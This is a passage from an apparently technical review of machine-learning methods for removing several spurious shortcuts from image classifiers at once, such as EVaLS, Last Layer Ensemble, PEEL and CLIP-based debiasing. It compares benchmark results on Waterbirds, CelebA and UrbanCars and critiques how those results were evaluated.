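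To test the individual steps, Ghaznavi and colleagues replaced them one at a time. The figures are worst-group accuracies over three runs.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVaLS | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| Refit on misclassified examples and as many random correct ones | 77.8% | 85.9% | 78.4% |
| Environments from the ERM network's own errors | 82.1% | 48.4% | 79.2% |
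| Environments from the errors of a random last layer | 88.7% | 78.1% | 82.4% |

Selecting by loss worked better than selecting by error on two of the three datasets. On CelebA, using the ERM network's errors as environments brought worst-group accuracy almost back to ERM's 47.4%. Ghaznavi and colleagues explain that some misclassified images have wrong labels or are corrupted, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to robustness.

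A random last layer worked as well as EIIL on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Their validation sets are balanced or nearly balanced, so almost any large subset of the images would expose a model that relies on the background. On CelebA, where the validation set keeps the spurious correlation, EIIL was seven points better.

The paper's own table contradicts its claim that EVaLS outperforms DFR when both select models on inferred environments. DFR scored 92.2% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA under that rule, though it still had group labels for refitting the last layer.

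### A hidden colour in Dominoes-CMF

The strongest evidence for EVaLS against an unlabelled shortcut comes from Dominoes-CMF, the two-shortcut benchmark that Ghaznavi and colleagues built. The upper half of each image is a CIFAR-10 photograph of a vehicle or an animal, and the task is to tell which. The lower half has two spurious attributes:

- *Style* is whether the picture shows a handwritten digit or an item of clothing. It agrees with the label in 75% of images and is labelled.
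- *Colour* is red or green. It agrees with the label in 85%, 90% or 95% of images, depending on the version, and is unlabelled.

The two spurious attributes are independent given the class. In the 95% version, the smallest of the eight groups has 250 of the 40,000 images. DFR and EVaLS-GL use the style labels, while EVaLS uses no labels for either attribute. The table gives accuracy on the worst of all eight groups, with average accuracy in brackets.

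| Method | Colour at 85% | Colour at 90% | Colour at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.3% (97.1%) | 50.6% (96.1%) | 36.8% (95.4%) |
| DFR | 70.7% (86.2%) | 60.2% (84.6%) | 42.7% (81.5%) |
| EVaLS-GL | 70.1% (82.5%) | 63.6% (78.7%) | 48.5% (77.0%) |
| EVaLS | 73.0% (81.5%) | 67.1% (78.6%) | 51.2% (77.5%) |

Ghaznavi and colleagues report that DFR's performance drops by 34.55% in the hardest version, relative to an oracle that uses DFR with labels for both attributes. The appendix table of results omits the oracle, but if the drop is in percentage points, the oracle scored about 77.3%. DFR with style labels scored about six points higher than ERM.

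EVaLS was 8.4 points better than DFR, so using fewer labels helped here. Its advantage over EVaLS-GL was 2.6 points in the hardest version and within run-to-run variation in the easiest. EVaLS was about 26 points below the implied oracle. Its worst-group accuracy of 51.2% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes at random, and reaching it lowered average accuracy by 18 points.

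The benchmark's design favours a method that relies on losses. Averaging the published group accuracies over the two classes shows how the ERM network used each cue when colour agreed in 95% of images:

| Atypical cues | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.4% |
| Style only | 98.0% |
| Colour only | 65.8% |
| Both | 38.0% |

On its own, an atypical style lowered performance by 1.4 points and an atypical colour by 33.6. Colour, the unlabelled cue, was far more damaging, so the network's losses mainly reflected it, while the labels described style. Labelling the stronger shortcut and hiding the weaker one would be a harder test for EVaLS, because high losses would then mostly repeat information already in the labels.

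### Why the evaluations disagree

Li and colleagues conclude that methods with inferred groups still reduce reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another. Ghaznavi and colleagues conclude that annotation-free methods reduce reliance on labelled and unlabelled shortcuts better than methods that use labels. Both teams used UrbanCars but ran different experiments on it.

| | Li and colleagues | Ghaznavi and colleagues |
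|---|---|---|
| Main methods with inferred groups | LfF, JTT, EIIL and DebiAN | EVaLS |
| Images that correct the model | Training images, where each shortcut agrees with the label in 95% | Half of the validation set |
| Basis for choosing a model | Worst of the eight groups | Worst inferred environment |
| Reported measure | Three separate gaps | Worst of the eight groups |

The images probably matter most, since the official validation set is balanced over both shortcuts. DFR reached 79.6% accuracy in the worst group in Ghaznavi and colleagues' tests, far above its results in Li and colleagues' experiments. EVaLS scored 2.5 points higher than that, a difference of between one and two images in a group of 62.

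The largest $k$ that Ghaznavi and colleagues tried on UrbanCars was 63. Half of a 500-image validation set has about 125 images per class, so the 63 highest-loss and 63 lowest-loss images in each class make up the whole class. At that setting, EVaLS does not select by loss and simply refits on class-balanced images.

It is also unclear how many labels the competing methods had. According to the EVaLS appendix, the training and validation groups on UrbanCars use only one of the two shortcuts. But group DRO's average accuracy in the paper is 84.2%, close to the 84.1% that the figures of Li and colleagues imply for group DRO with both sets of labels. Their figures imply 74.5% with either set alone.

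The rest of the disagreement comes from the different measures, as Alavi's rerun of JTT on a rebuilt UrbanCars illustrates. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% with ERM to 71.2%, a large success by the EVaLS paper's measure. The background gap closed, but the object gap widened from 10.1 to 16.4 points, which is the Whac-a-Mole effect that Li and colleagues describe. The same models therefore support both conclusions. EVaLS may behave the same way, but its published UrbanCars results don't include the separate gaps needed to check.

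JTT's scores vary too much to rank it. Its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 79.5% in the EVaLS paper and 71.2% in Alavi's rerun. In the earlier experiments it was no higher than 55.8%, because that was the pooled accuracy on images with two misleading cues. On CelebA, the published figure is 81.1%, but Alavi obtained 49.8%.

### Heatmaps, network depth and latent features

Errors and losses give only one number per example, which isn't enough to tell whether the background or the object caused a mistake. ExMap, a 2024 method, instead computes heatmaps of the image regions that drive the ERM network's prediction, clusters them and treats the clusters as pseudo-groups. Images that the network classifies by the background should fall into a different cluster from those it classifies by the object at the side, so a single error set doesn't have to represent both shortcuts.

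*Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) reports that ExMap had a background gap of 5.9 points, an object gap of 9.9 and a joint gap of 30.7 on UrbanCars, all smaller than ERM's. It doesn't give ExMap's in-distribution accuracy, so the smaller gaps could partly reflect worse results on ordinary images. Heatmaps also can only distinguish cues that appear in different parts of the image. A heatmap would highlight the same region for a colour tint over the whole bird as for the bird's shape.

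Partition-and-Debias (2023) looks for different shortcuts at different depths of the network. It attaches small classifiers, called experts, to different layers, and a gating module combines their predictions. The design assumes that shortcuts differ in complexity, so that a colour might be detectable in early layers and a type of scene only in later ones. Two cues of similar complexity, such as two kinds of background object, could end up with the same expert.

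ShortcutProbe searches the trained network's feature space for directions shared by misclassified examples and correctly classified examples of the class the network wrongly predicted. For instance, a waterbird on land that is misclassified as a landbird shares the features for land with a correctly classified landbird. The method then refits the last layer so that those directions contribute less. Because it looks for a set of directions, it can in principle find more than one shortcut at once.

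ShortcutProbe's high score on UrbanCars may be largely due to balanced validation images. On the one-to-one split of Spawrious, a dataset of dogs in different locations, Alavi measured a worst-group accuracy of 55.1% for both ShortcutProbe and ERM. On the many-to-many split, ShortcutProbe scored 32.7% and ERM 34.1%. But in the same set of runs, ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 44.8% to 82.4%, so it doesn't fail on every dataset.

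### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods try to make the reference model as biased as possible before they use its mistakes. Zhao and Zhang do this in stages:

1. Train a network on a random 10% of the training data.
2. In each class, keep the half of all training examples that it classifies with the most confidence, and train a new network on those. Few atypical examples survive this filter.
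3. Repeat the second step, three times by default.
4. Record the class that the final biased network predicts for each training example, and use it as the value of an unnamed spurious attribute.

From images like those in UrbanCars, the filter mostly keeps the ones in which both cues are typical. A network trained on the kept images sees few examples that separate the two cues, so it can learn to use both.

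The second part of the method, FG-CCDB, reweights the training set. Let $M_{ij}$ be the number of examples of class $j$ that the biased network assigns to class $i$, $P_{ij}$ their share of class $j$, and $q_i$ the share of all examples assigned to class $i$. Each example then has the weight

$$w_{ij}=\frac{q_i}{P_{ij}M_{ij}}.$$

The stated aim is to give every class the same mix of predicted values, which would make those values uninformative about the label. The printed formula gives atypical examples more weight than this aim requires. With two equal classes and one shortcut that agrees with the label 95% of the time, atypical examples would need 19 times the weight of typical ones. The formula gives them 361 times the weight, so the shortcut agrees with the label in only 5% of the weighted data. Zhao and Zhang defend more aggressive weights by arguing that majority groups are more diverse.

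Another method in their comparison, Diffusing DeBias (DDB), amplifies the bias by training the reference network on typical images produced by a generative model. The table gives the UrbanCars results, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Accuracy where both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 | 28.4% |
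| DDB | 86.4% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 86.3% |
| FG-CCDB | 93.0% | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 88.1% |

Neither method widened any gap. FG-CCDB's accuracy over the whole balanced test set works out at 89.0%, about the same as domain-independent training with labels for both shortcuts (88.3%). This is better evidence than the EVaLS result because FG-CCDB trains on the biased training images. However, it still chooses the final model by worst-class accuracy on the validation set, which may be the balanced one.

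The pseudo-groups were only moderately accurate. The F1 score for the smallest UrbanCars group was 0.62, where F1 combines the share of true members found with the share of assignments that are correct. Zhao and Zhang expect the signal to weaken when the atypical examples are confined to one class, as in CelebA, where only blond men form a minority.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, respond to a different weakness, which is that all of these signals come from the model under repair. Their method, CHORD, also uses the features of other pretrained networks:

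1. In each network's feature space, mark every example that lies closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of its own.
2. Return to the original model's features, and rescale them to shrink the difference between marked and unmarked examples of the same class.
3. Keep the marked examples that now lie closest to their own class, provided the original features had also misplaced them.
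4. Refit the last layer on equal numbers of these examples and ordinary ones. Examples that several networks marked appear more often.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with the original features alone and 89.1% with all networks. Replacing the six extra networks' marks with random ones lowered it to 75.3%, so the gain doesn't come merely from adding more candidates.

CHORD has no published UrbanCars result. The nearest thing to a test with several attributes uses CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 recordings of actors speaking with one of six emotions, which the model must recognise. The same CHORD model is scored under five definitions of the groups. The group DRO column gives results for a separate model in each row, trained with labels for that row's attribute.

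| Attribute that defines the groups | ERM | Group DRO | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 62.0% | 59.4% | 66.7% |
| Race (two categories) | 61.5% | 57.9% | 69.6% |
| Age (two categories) | 62.5% | 64.2% | 69.4% |
| Age (four categories) | 52.6% | 57.9% | 64.5% |
| Sex and race together | 59.5% | 56.7% | 64.9% |

CHORD performed best under all five definitions without using any of these labels. But a low score for one group doesn't show that the model used the attribute as a shortcut, since some speakers may be harder to understand. Group DRO did worse than ERM on three of the five attributes even with the right labels, which suggests either that these attributes were not shortcuts or that the single, untuned group DRO runs were poor. Li, Liu and colleagues claim robustness to several group definitions, but they don't claim to recover separate shortcuts.

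CHORD's third step also limits what the extra networks can contribute, because an example counts only if the original features already placed it nearer to another class. In Alavi's CIFAR-10 experiments, one ERM network did not use the striped pattern until the other shortcuts were gone, so that pattern would have produced few such examples.

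## Changing suspected cues with augmented and edited inputs

Inferring groups depends on finding images in which a shortcut already fails. A developer can instead create such images by changing the cue and keeping the class label. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of bird pictures. If a program cuts out each bird and pastes it onto a land or water scene chosen at random, the background matches the label in 50% of the new pictures. Nobody has to label the original backgrounds, because the new scenes are chosen without regard to them.

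Editing can also create a picture of a waterbird on land when the training set has none, which group-balanced subsampling cannot do. The developer has to know or guess that the background is a problem, and be able to change it without changing the bird. Replacing backgrounds does not address a model's reliance on a watermark printed over the finished picture.

### One augmentation can worsen another cue

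Data augmentation means applying such changes automatically during training. Li and colleagues tried three targeted augmentations on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50. One printed watermarks on images and another replaced backgrounds. The third was style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, changing its textures but mostly keeping its shapes. The table gives the effects in percentage points, and its last row shows a method that combines all three augmentations.

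| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Fall with watermark | Rise on cartons with watermark | Fall on restyled images | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No targeted augmentation | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermarks | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Style transfer | 75.9% | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Backgrounds | 76.0% | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

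Each augmentation reduced reliance on the cue it targeted. But style transfer and background replacement each raised the watermark gap for cartons from 30 to 36 points. Li and colleagues explain that the watermark survives both changes and can stand out more afterwards.

These increases are small. Six points on cartons is three images out of 50, and the fall in accuracy over all classes barely changed. A ResNet-50 trained entirely on restyled images had a carton gap of 52 points, compared with 40 for an ordinary one. But adding the watermark reduced its accuracy over all classes by less (17.3 points against 26.7), so the two measures give conflicting evidence on whether it relied more on watermarks.

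Results on UrbanCars are stronger evidence that an augmentation can make a shortcut more harmful. CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation, pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. It reduced the object gap from 11.2 to 4.8 points but widened the background gap from 15.3 to 45.0. Accuracy on images where both cues mislead fell from 28.4% with ordinary training to 10.1% with CutMix. Presumably the background helps predict a label mixed by area, because it fills much of each picture.

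### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues argue that a single classifier has trouble learning from augmentations that work against each other. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, gives each augmentation its own output layer:

1. Choose one augmentation for each known shortcut, and treat unaltered images as a further type.
2. Train a separate last layer on each type of image, on top of a shared feature extractor.
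3. Train another classifier on the same features to recognise which augmentation an image has undergone.
4. At test time, use that classifier's probabilities to weigh the scores from the last layers.

If $f_d(x)$ is the score from the layer for augmentation $d$, the combined score is

$$f(x)=\sum_d P(d\mid x)\,f_d(x).$$

An image that looks restyled thus gets its prediction mostly from the layer trained on restyled images. When the feature extractor is also being trained, the method stops the augmentation classifier from updating it. Otherwise the extractor would learn to represent the shortcuts to recognise the augmentations.

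On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues swapped backgrounds and objects between the two classes. In-distribution accuracy was 96.7%, with gaps of 2.1 points for background, 2.7 for object and 5.9 for both together. These figures work out to 94.1% accuracy on the whole balanced test set, compared with 88.3% for domain-independent training with labels for both shortcuts.

Li and colleagues state that the method receives the number and types of shortcuts. They also selected the UrbanCars model using validation labels for both shortcuts. The result therefore shows that a developer who knows the types of shortcut does not need shortcut labels on the training images, but it does not show whether the method works on a shortcut that nobody suspects.

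On ImageNet, replacing the full method's separate last layers with a single one trained on all the augmentations only slightly increased the drop caused by watermarks, to 6.7 points, but increased the drop on restyled images from about 61 points to 66.8. Keeping the separate layers but averaging them equally, without the augmentation classifier, increased the drop caused by watermarks to 17.8 points.

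Part of the success comes from testing on the same kinds of change used in training. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, which none of the three augmentations reproduces exactly. The drop in accuracy on ImageNet-R shrank only from 56.2 to 54.9 points, while style transfer alone reduced it to 53.2.

### PEEL and the choice of edits

A developer may have many possible edits and not know which ones matter. PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), the method that Alavi proposes, chooses among them by measuring how each affects a trained model:

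1. Train a model with ERM and propose candidate types of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply each type to held-out images. An automatic validator discards edits that seem to have changed the core feature.
3. Measure the average absolute change in the model's margin. Keep the types that change it significantly more than harmless edits such as flipping or cropping.
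4. Audit a random sample of the accepted edits of each remaining type, and drop the type if too many of them changed the core feature.
5. Retrain the model on edited images, using every type kept so far.
6. Repeat from the second step until no new type passes.

The audit is essential because some edits should change a model's output. The Waterbirds-2S experiments use bird pictures with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. One candidate edit pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the old label. This changed the model's output, as did changing the background or the watermark, so all three edits passed the third step. The audit found that all 50 sampled bird swaps were bad and removed that edit.

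With the audit, PEEL reached 98.2% worst-group accuracy, the same as when Alavi covered both shortcuts directly. Without it, PEEL reached 85.6%. The audit identifies which cue is the core feature, information that the training data lack. No person audited any edits in these experiments, because the pictures were assembled from known parts and software could check the answers.

The audit uses an upper confidence bound because a small sample can miss rare errors. If 5.8% of all edits were bad, a sample of 50 would contain no bad edits about 5% of the time. A sample of 50 with no bad edits therefore gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8%. Alavi drops a type if its bound exceeds 15%.

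PEEL also produces a bound on the final model's error under the edits it has tested. If $e$ is the model's error on ordinary data, $\Gamma_t$ the share of predictions that accepted edits of type $t$ change, and $\bar\delta_t$ the audit's upper bound, then the error on any mixture of ordinary images and valid edits is at most

$$e+\max_t\frac{\Gamma_t}{1-\bar\delta_t},$$

plus allowances for sampling error. This assumes that whether an edit is valid and accepted does not depend on the content of the image. On Waterbirds-2S the bound was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. The bound does not cover shortcuts outside the list of edits, or several edits applied to the same image.

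### Why counting changed predictions can miss a shortcut

Counting how many predictions an edit changes can miss a shortcut that the model uses. When several shortcuts point to the same class, changing one can leave the prediction the same because the others still support it.

If a model's core cue contributes 1 to the margin and its two shortcuts contribute 0.8 each, the margin on a typical image is 2.6. Switching either shortcut lowers the margin to 1.0, so if every test image is typical, editing one shortcut never changes a prediction. Switching both lowers the margin to −0.6, and the model is wrong. Measuring the margin instead of the prediction shows a change of 1.6 for each shortcut.

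On cat and dog pictures with eight artificial shortcuts, a test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five training runs. The margin test found all eight in every run, and worst-group accuracy reached 71.2%.

The simpler count works in Alavi's logistic model because its data include images in which some shortcuts are already atypical, and one more change to those images can change the prediction. A developer cannot rely on having enough such images when the shortcuts are strong.

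### How many bad edits a model can tolerate

A *false accept* is an edit that changes the core feature but passes the validator and keeps the old label. For example, if a generative model turns a landbird into a waterbird while replacing the background, and the label remains "landbird", the image trains the classifier to rely less on the bird.

Alavi's additive model, in which each cue's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right, gives the number of such errors that training can tolerate. Suppose the core cue is right with probability $p$ and a fraction $\delta$ of the edits reverse it. In the edited data, it is then right with probability

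$$p_\delta=p(1-\delta)+(1-p)\delta=p-\delta(2p-1).$$

Let $R$ be the total weight of the uncovered shortcuts. The core cue outweighs them when $\log\frac{p_\delta}{1-p_\delta}>R$, which is the same as $p_\delta>\sigma(R)$, where $\sigma(R)=1/(1+e^{-R})$. Solving for $\delta$ gives the tolerance:

$$\delta<\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}.$$

With a single uncovered shortcut, $\sigma(R)$ is simply that shortcut's reliability. For a core cue that is right 99% of the time, the tolerances are:

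| Uncovered shortcuts | Calculation | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.99 − 0.50) / 0.98 | 50% |
| One, right 95% of the time | (0.99 − 0.95) / 0.98 | about 4% |
| Two, each right 95% of the time | (0.99 − 0.997) / 0.98 | none |

If the edits cover every shortcut, the core cue only has to be right more often than wrong. If they miss one, only a few errors are tolerable, and if they miss two, those two together outweigh the core cue even when every edit is perfect. The formula assumes that false accepts occur at random and that every training image is edited.

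A network that fits its training data perfectly can be even more fragile. Suppose the edits cover the watermark but not the background, and a false accept shows a waterbird on land with the label "landbird". A genuine picture of a waterbird on land has a matching bird and background but needs the label "waterbird". A classifier that ignores the watermark and fits the false accept must therefore misclassify the genuine picture.

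Alavi's simulation of this case had no examples in which an uncovered shortcut was atypical. One false accept among 1,000 training examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance to false accepts.

### Bad edits on bird pictures

Alavi then added false accepts to Waterbirds-2S at controlled rates. With only the background covered, a 5% rate lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Ordinary training reached 66.5%, so a small share of bad edits removed the benefit. Training to a perfect fit did worse, at 47.2%.

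The network had also largely stopped relying on the bird. When Alavi replaced the bird in test pictures with one from the other class, the prediction matched the new bird's class in 18% of cases, compared with 90% when training included no false accepts.

The formula had predicted a tolerance of 10%, because it assumed equally common classes. Only 21% of the training images show waterbirds. A model can therefore gain accuracy by leaning towards "landbird", which reduces the margin for every waterbird. If $\pi$ is the share of one class, the corrected tolerance is

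$$\delta^*_\pi=\frac{p-\sigma\!\left(R+\left|\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right|\right)}{2p-1}.$$

The imbalance acts like another uncovered shortcut, here with a weight of 1.32. The watermark is right 90% of the time, so its weight is 2.20. For a nearly perfect core cue, the tolerance with the watermark uncovered is $1-\sigma(2.20+1.32)$, or about 3%. With both shortcuts covered, the imbalance lowers the tolerance from 50% to 21%.

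Both figures match the points where accuracy collapsed, and at rates of 20% or more the fully covered model predicted "landbird" for everything. But Alavi derived the correction after seeing the original prediction fail, so the match is not an independent test.

With all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy in the cat and dog networks declined gradually from 73.3% to 54.7% as the false-accept rate rose to 30%, with no such sharp threshold. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning about partial coverage than as an exact limit for deep networks.

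PEEL's retraining step can make false accepts more harmful. Besides the usual loss, it penalises differences between the model's predictions for an original image and its edited version. If the edit changed the bird, this penalty pushes the model to ignore the bird. At a false-accept rate of 10% on Waterbirds-2S, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

### Proposing edits from a model's mistakes

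The basic version of PEEL starts with a list of candidate edits that somebody wrote. A second version, MD-PEEL (mistake-driven PEEL), generates its own candidates:

1. For each class, collect the held-out images on which the model is wrong or least sure, and the training images that it classifies correctly with the largest margins.
2. Use a vision–language model, which handles both images and text, to caption both sets, and find concepts that are more common in one than in the other.
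3. Use a language model to turn the differences into hypotheses about the setting, and discard those that describe the object itself.
4. Convert each hypothesis into edits that add or remove the suspected feature, and test them as in PEEL.

On UrbanCars, this procedure showed that difficult images of urban cars often contained rural landscapes and animals. Depending on the class, 73% to 80% of the difficult images had an atypical background or object, while none of the high-margin images did.

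Alavi edited the pictures in two ways. *Exact edits* used the parts that the benchmark pictures were assembled from, so the software could replace a background without changing the car. *Generated edits* used image-generation models to redraw part of the picture. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | Best result with group labels | MD-PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, generated edits |
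|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2S | 66.5% | 89.6% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 92.2% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 89.9% | not possible | 42.8% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 80.1% | not possible | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 44.1% | not possible | 46.5% |

With exact edits, MD-PEEL did better than every method that used group labels, and all three UrbanCars gaps were within two points of zero. However, the available edits were the same operations that create the shortcuts in the benchmarks: a background swap, a watermark switch and a swap of the object beside the car.

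The language model only had to match each hypothesis to one of these operations or to none. A hypothesis about "sailboats" had no matching operation, so MD-PEEL dropped it without a test. In the first round, the statistical test rejected none of the 89 hypotheses that had a match, so the prepared library did all of the filtering. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can select from known answers, not whether it can discover new types of shortcut.

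Alavi also found that the statistical test was too lenient. It accepted 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another. After seeing the results, Alavi added placebos to the harmless edits used for comparison, which fixed the problem without changing the final choices of edits.

### Why generated edits did less well

Generated edits rarely damaged the object, which changed in at most 0.3% of the training images where Alavi could check. More often, they left the shortcut in place. On the bird and car datasets, only 14% to 43% of accepted test edits changed the type of background, although not every edit was meant to. The image generators also almost always failed to add or remove a watermark.

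On UrbanCars, accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% over three complete runs. In the first run, inpainting (redrawing a masked region) replaced the whole background, including the object in it. This reduced the object gap to 2.8 points, but the background gap remained at 12.1 points.

An audit can remove the edit needed to correct a shortcut, as happened in one CelebA run. MD-PEEL correctly identified the gender shortcut, but the audit flagged 11 of 33 gender edits as also changing the hair colour or the person. The gender edit was dropped, leaving only edits for beards and a sports stadium, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%. The other two runs kept no edits and returned the original ERM models. Worst-group accuracy averaged 42.8% over the three runs, slightly below ERM's 44.8%.

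The Spawrious results are more encouraging because no exact edits exist for those dog pictures. Worst-group accuracy rose by 18 points on the one-to-one split and by 12 on the many-to-many split, where MD-PEEL did slightly better than the best method that uses group labels.

A more open-ended search failed in Alavi's experiments. It trained a network to generate edits that would change the classifier's predictions, and used CLIP to check whether the object was still recognisable. On the cat and dog pictures, the network replaced 70% to 99% of the image with a nearly fixed pattern. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that destroyed or changed the core feature on the cat and dog pictures, and 92% of such edits on Waterbirds-2S. Even with a perfect validator, the search never found a simple background swap.

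### BiasEdit and two biases in CelebA

Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, look for shortcuts in the training data without first examining a classifier's mistakes. Their method works as follows:

1. A vision–language model lists keywords for each image.
2. For each class, the method keeps keywords that make the class more likely, and removes the class name itself.
3. It chooses the keyword with the highest mutual information with the class, $I(Z;W)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid W)$. Here $Z$ records whether the image belongs to the class, $W$ whether it has the keyword, and $H$ is uncertainty.
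4. An image editor changes the suspected attribute and keeps the class, or changes the class and keeps the attribute. In the second case, the new image gets the new label.
5. A classifier trains on the original and edited images together.

If most young people in a dataset are women, for example, the method edits some images of young women to show young men and others to show old women. The mutual-information step prevents the method from choosing a keyword that appears in only one or two images.

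Seo and colleagues tested two biases at once by rebuilding CelebA so that smiling was associated with being female and young. The two highest-ranked keywords were "female" and "young" for smiling faces, and "male" and "middle-aged" for non-smiling faces. Their method raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% with ordinary training to 63.4%, while in-distribution accuracy stayed at about 96.5%. The best of seven other debiasing methods reached 53.8% on the worst group.

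This is better evidence for generated edits than Alavi's CelebA result, but the two experiments use different labels and biases. Seo and colleagues used the top two keywords in a dataset they knew had two biases, whereas the standard procedure picks one keyword per class. They also don't report separate gaps for gender and age, so one of those gaps could have widened.

The method can also work when the training data contain no counterexamples. On a version of Waterbirds in which every training image had the typical background, accuracy on atypical images rose from 21.7% to 58.3%, still far below the 91.5% on typical images. If every edit had worked, typical backgrounds would have made up only a third of the enlarged training set. Either many edits failed, or the network learned to treat edited images differently from real ones.

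Mutual information cannot distinguish a shortcut from a core feature. If the most informative keyword for waterbirds were "webbed feet", the method would edit the feet and teach the classifier to ignore them. Removing the class name prevents only the most obvious version of this mistake. BiasEdit also has no validator or audit to catch edits that change the wrong feature.

### When using every edit works as well as choosing

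Selecting edits is not always worthwhile. In a language-inference experiment, Alavi trained models on MultiNLI's sentence pairs and tested them on HANS, a dataset designed to expose reliance on simple syntactic patterns. Alavi had twelve types of edit available for the training sentences.

| Training | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|
| ERM | 59.0% |
| Edits from the learned network | 62.3% |
| PEEL | 62.4% |
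| MD-PEEL | 62.8% |
| All 12 types of rewriting | 64.7% |

Using every type matched or beat every attempt to select among them. MD-PEEL identified only features of writing style. When a developer has a short list of edits that all preserve the label, omitting one risks leaving a shortcut unaddressed, and an unnecessary edit may do little harm.

This doesn't hold for every list. Applying random edits from the Waterbirds-2S library gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.3%, well below PEEL's 98.2%, because the library included the bird swap, which changes the core feature but keeps the label.

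## Naming shortcuts in words and removing them from frozen features

Editing a picture requires a program that can change the suspected cue and leave the object intact. With a model such as CLIP, a developer can instead change the feature vector that the model computes from the picture. CLIP has an image encoder $\phi_I$ and a text encoder $\phi_T$, and its training gave matching pictures and captions similar feature vectors. A developer can therefore classify pictures by writing a prompt $t_y$ for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and choosing the class whose prompt matches best:

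$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\ \langle\phi_I(x),\phi_T(t_y)\rangle.$$

This is called *zero-shot classification* because it needs no training examples for the task. The alternative is to train a linear classifier on the image features. Both methods keep the encoders frozen because retraining them takes a lot of compute. In *PRISM*, Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025) add that fitting CLIP to one task conflicts with its purpose as a general classifier.

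Because text and images share one feature space, words can help locate an attribute in the image features. Most text-guided methods build on the following procedure:

1. Name the suspected attribute and its values, for instance "water background" and "land background".
2. Encode both phrases and take the difference between them as the attribute's direction $v$.
3. Subtract the part of each image's feature vector that lies along this direction:

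$$x'=x-\frac{\langle x,v\rangle}{\langle v,v\rangle}\,v.$$

These methods need the spurious attribute to be named, but not labelled in any image. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023), a person writes the prompts that name it. In *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) ask a language model for the spurious differences between the classes. They also ask for the true differences, and their method, RoboShot, strengthens the corresponding directions.

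In one example, the estimated shortcut direction is slightly wrong. "Land" is defined as the negative of "water", and "waterbird" as the negative of "landbird". An image of a landbird on water has the features 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird. The waterbird prompt is 0.4 water + 0.6 waterbird, and the landbird prompt is 0.4 land + 0.6 landbird. The image scores 0.10 for waterbird and −0.10 for landbird, so the model wrongly predicts waterbird. Removing the direction 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird leaves −0.02 water + 0.22 landbird, which changes the scores to −0.14 for waterbird and 0.14 for landbird. This corrects the prediction but also removes about a quarter of the landbird component.

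Adila and colleagues bound how much of a harmful concept remains on average. The bound is proportional to the variance of the noise in the estimated directions. Their analysis assumes that the concepts are at right angles to one another and that every harmful concept has an estimated direction, so it gives no guarantee for a shortcut that nobody named. In tests on nine image and text datasets, they report an average improvement of 15.98% in worst-group accuracy.

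PRISM uses a language model to list likely spurious attributes from the class names, and to write scene descriptions that combine each class with each attribute. It then learns a projection of the feature space from these descriptions. If $z_{a,y}$ is the projected feature vector of a description with attribute $a$ and class $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\operatorname*{mean}_{y,\;a\ne a'}\big(1-\langle z_{a,y},z_{a',y}\rangle\big)+\operatorname*{mean}_{a,\;y\ne y'}\max\{0,\ \langle z_{a,y},z_{a,y'}\rangle-m\}.$$

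The first term pulls together descriptions of the same class with different attributes. The second pushes apart descriptions of different classes with the same attribute, until their similarity falls to $m$. PRISM-mini, a version that needs less compute, skips the training and removes all the named directions at once. Its projection is $P=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$, where the columns of $A$ are the attributes' text features.

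Molahasani and colleagues argue that language models can find spurious correlations because they learn from text which concepts occur together, such as camels and deserts. They tested their method, PRISM, on Waterbirds and CelebA, which each have one standard shortcut.

### A test with two shortcuts

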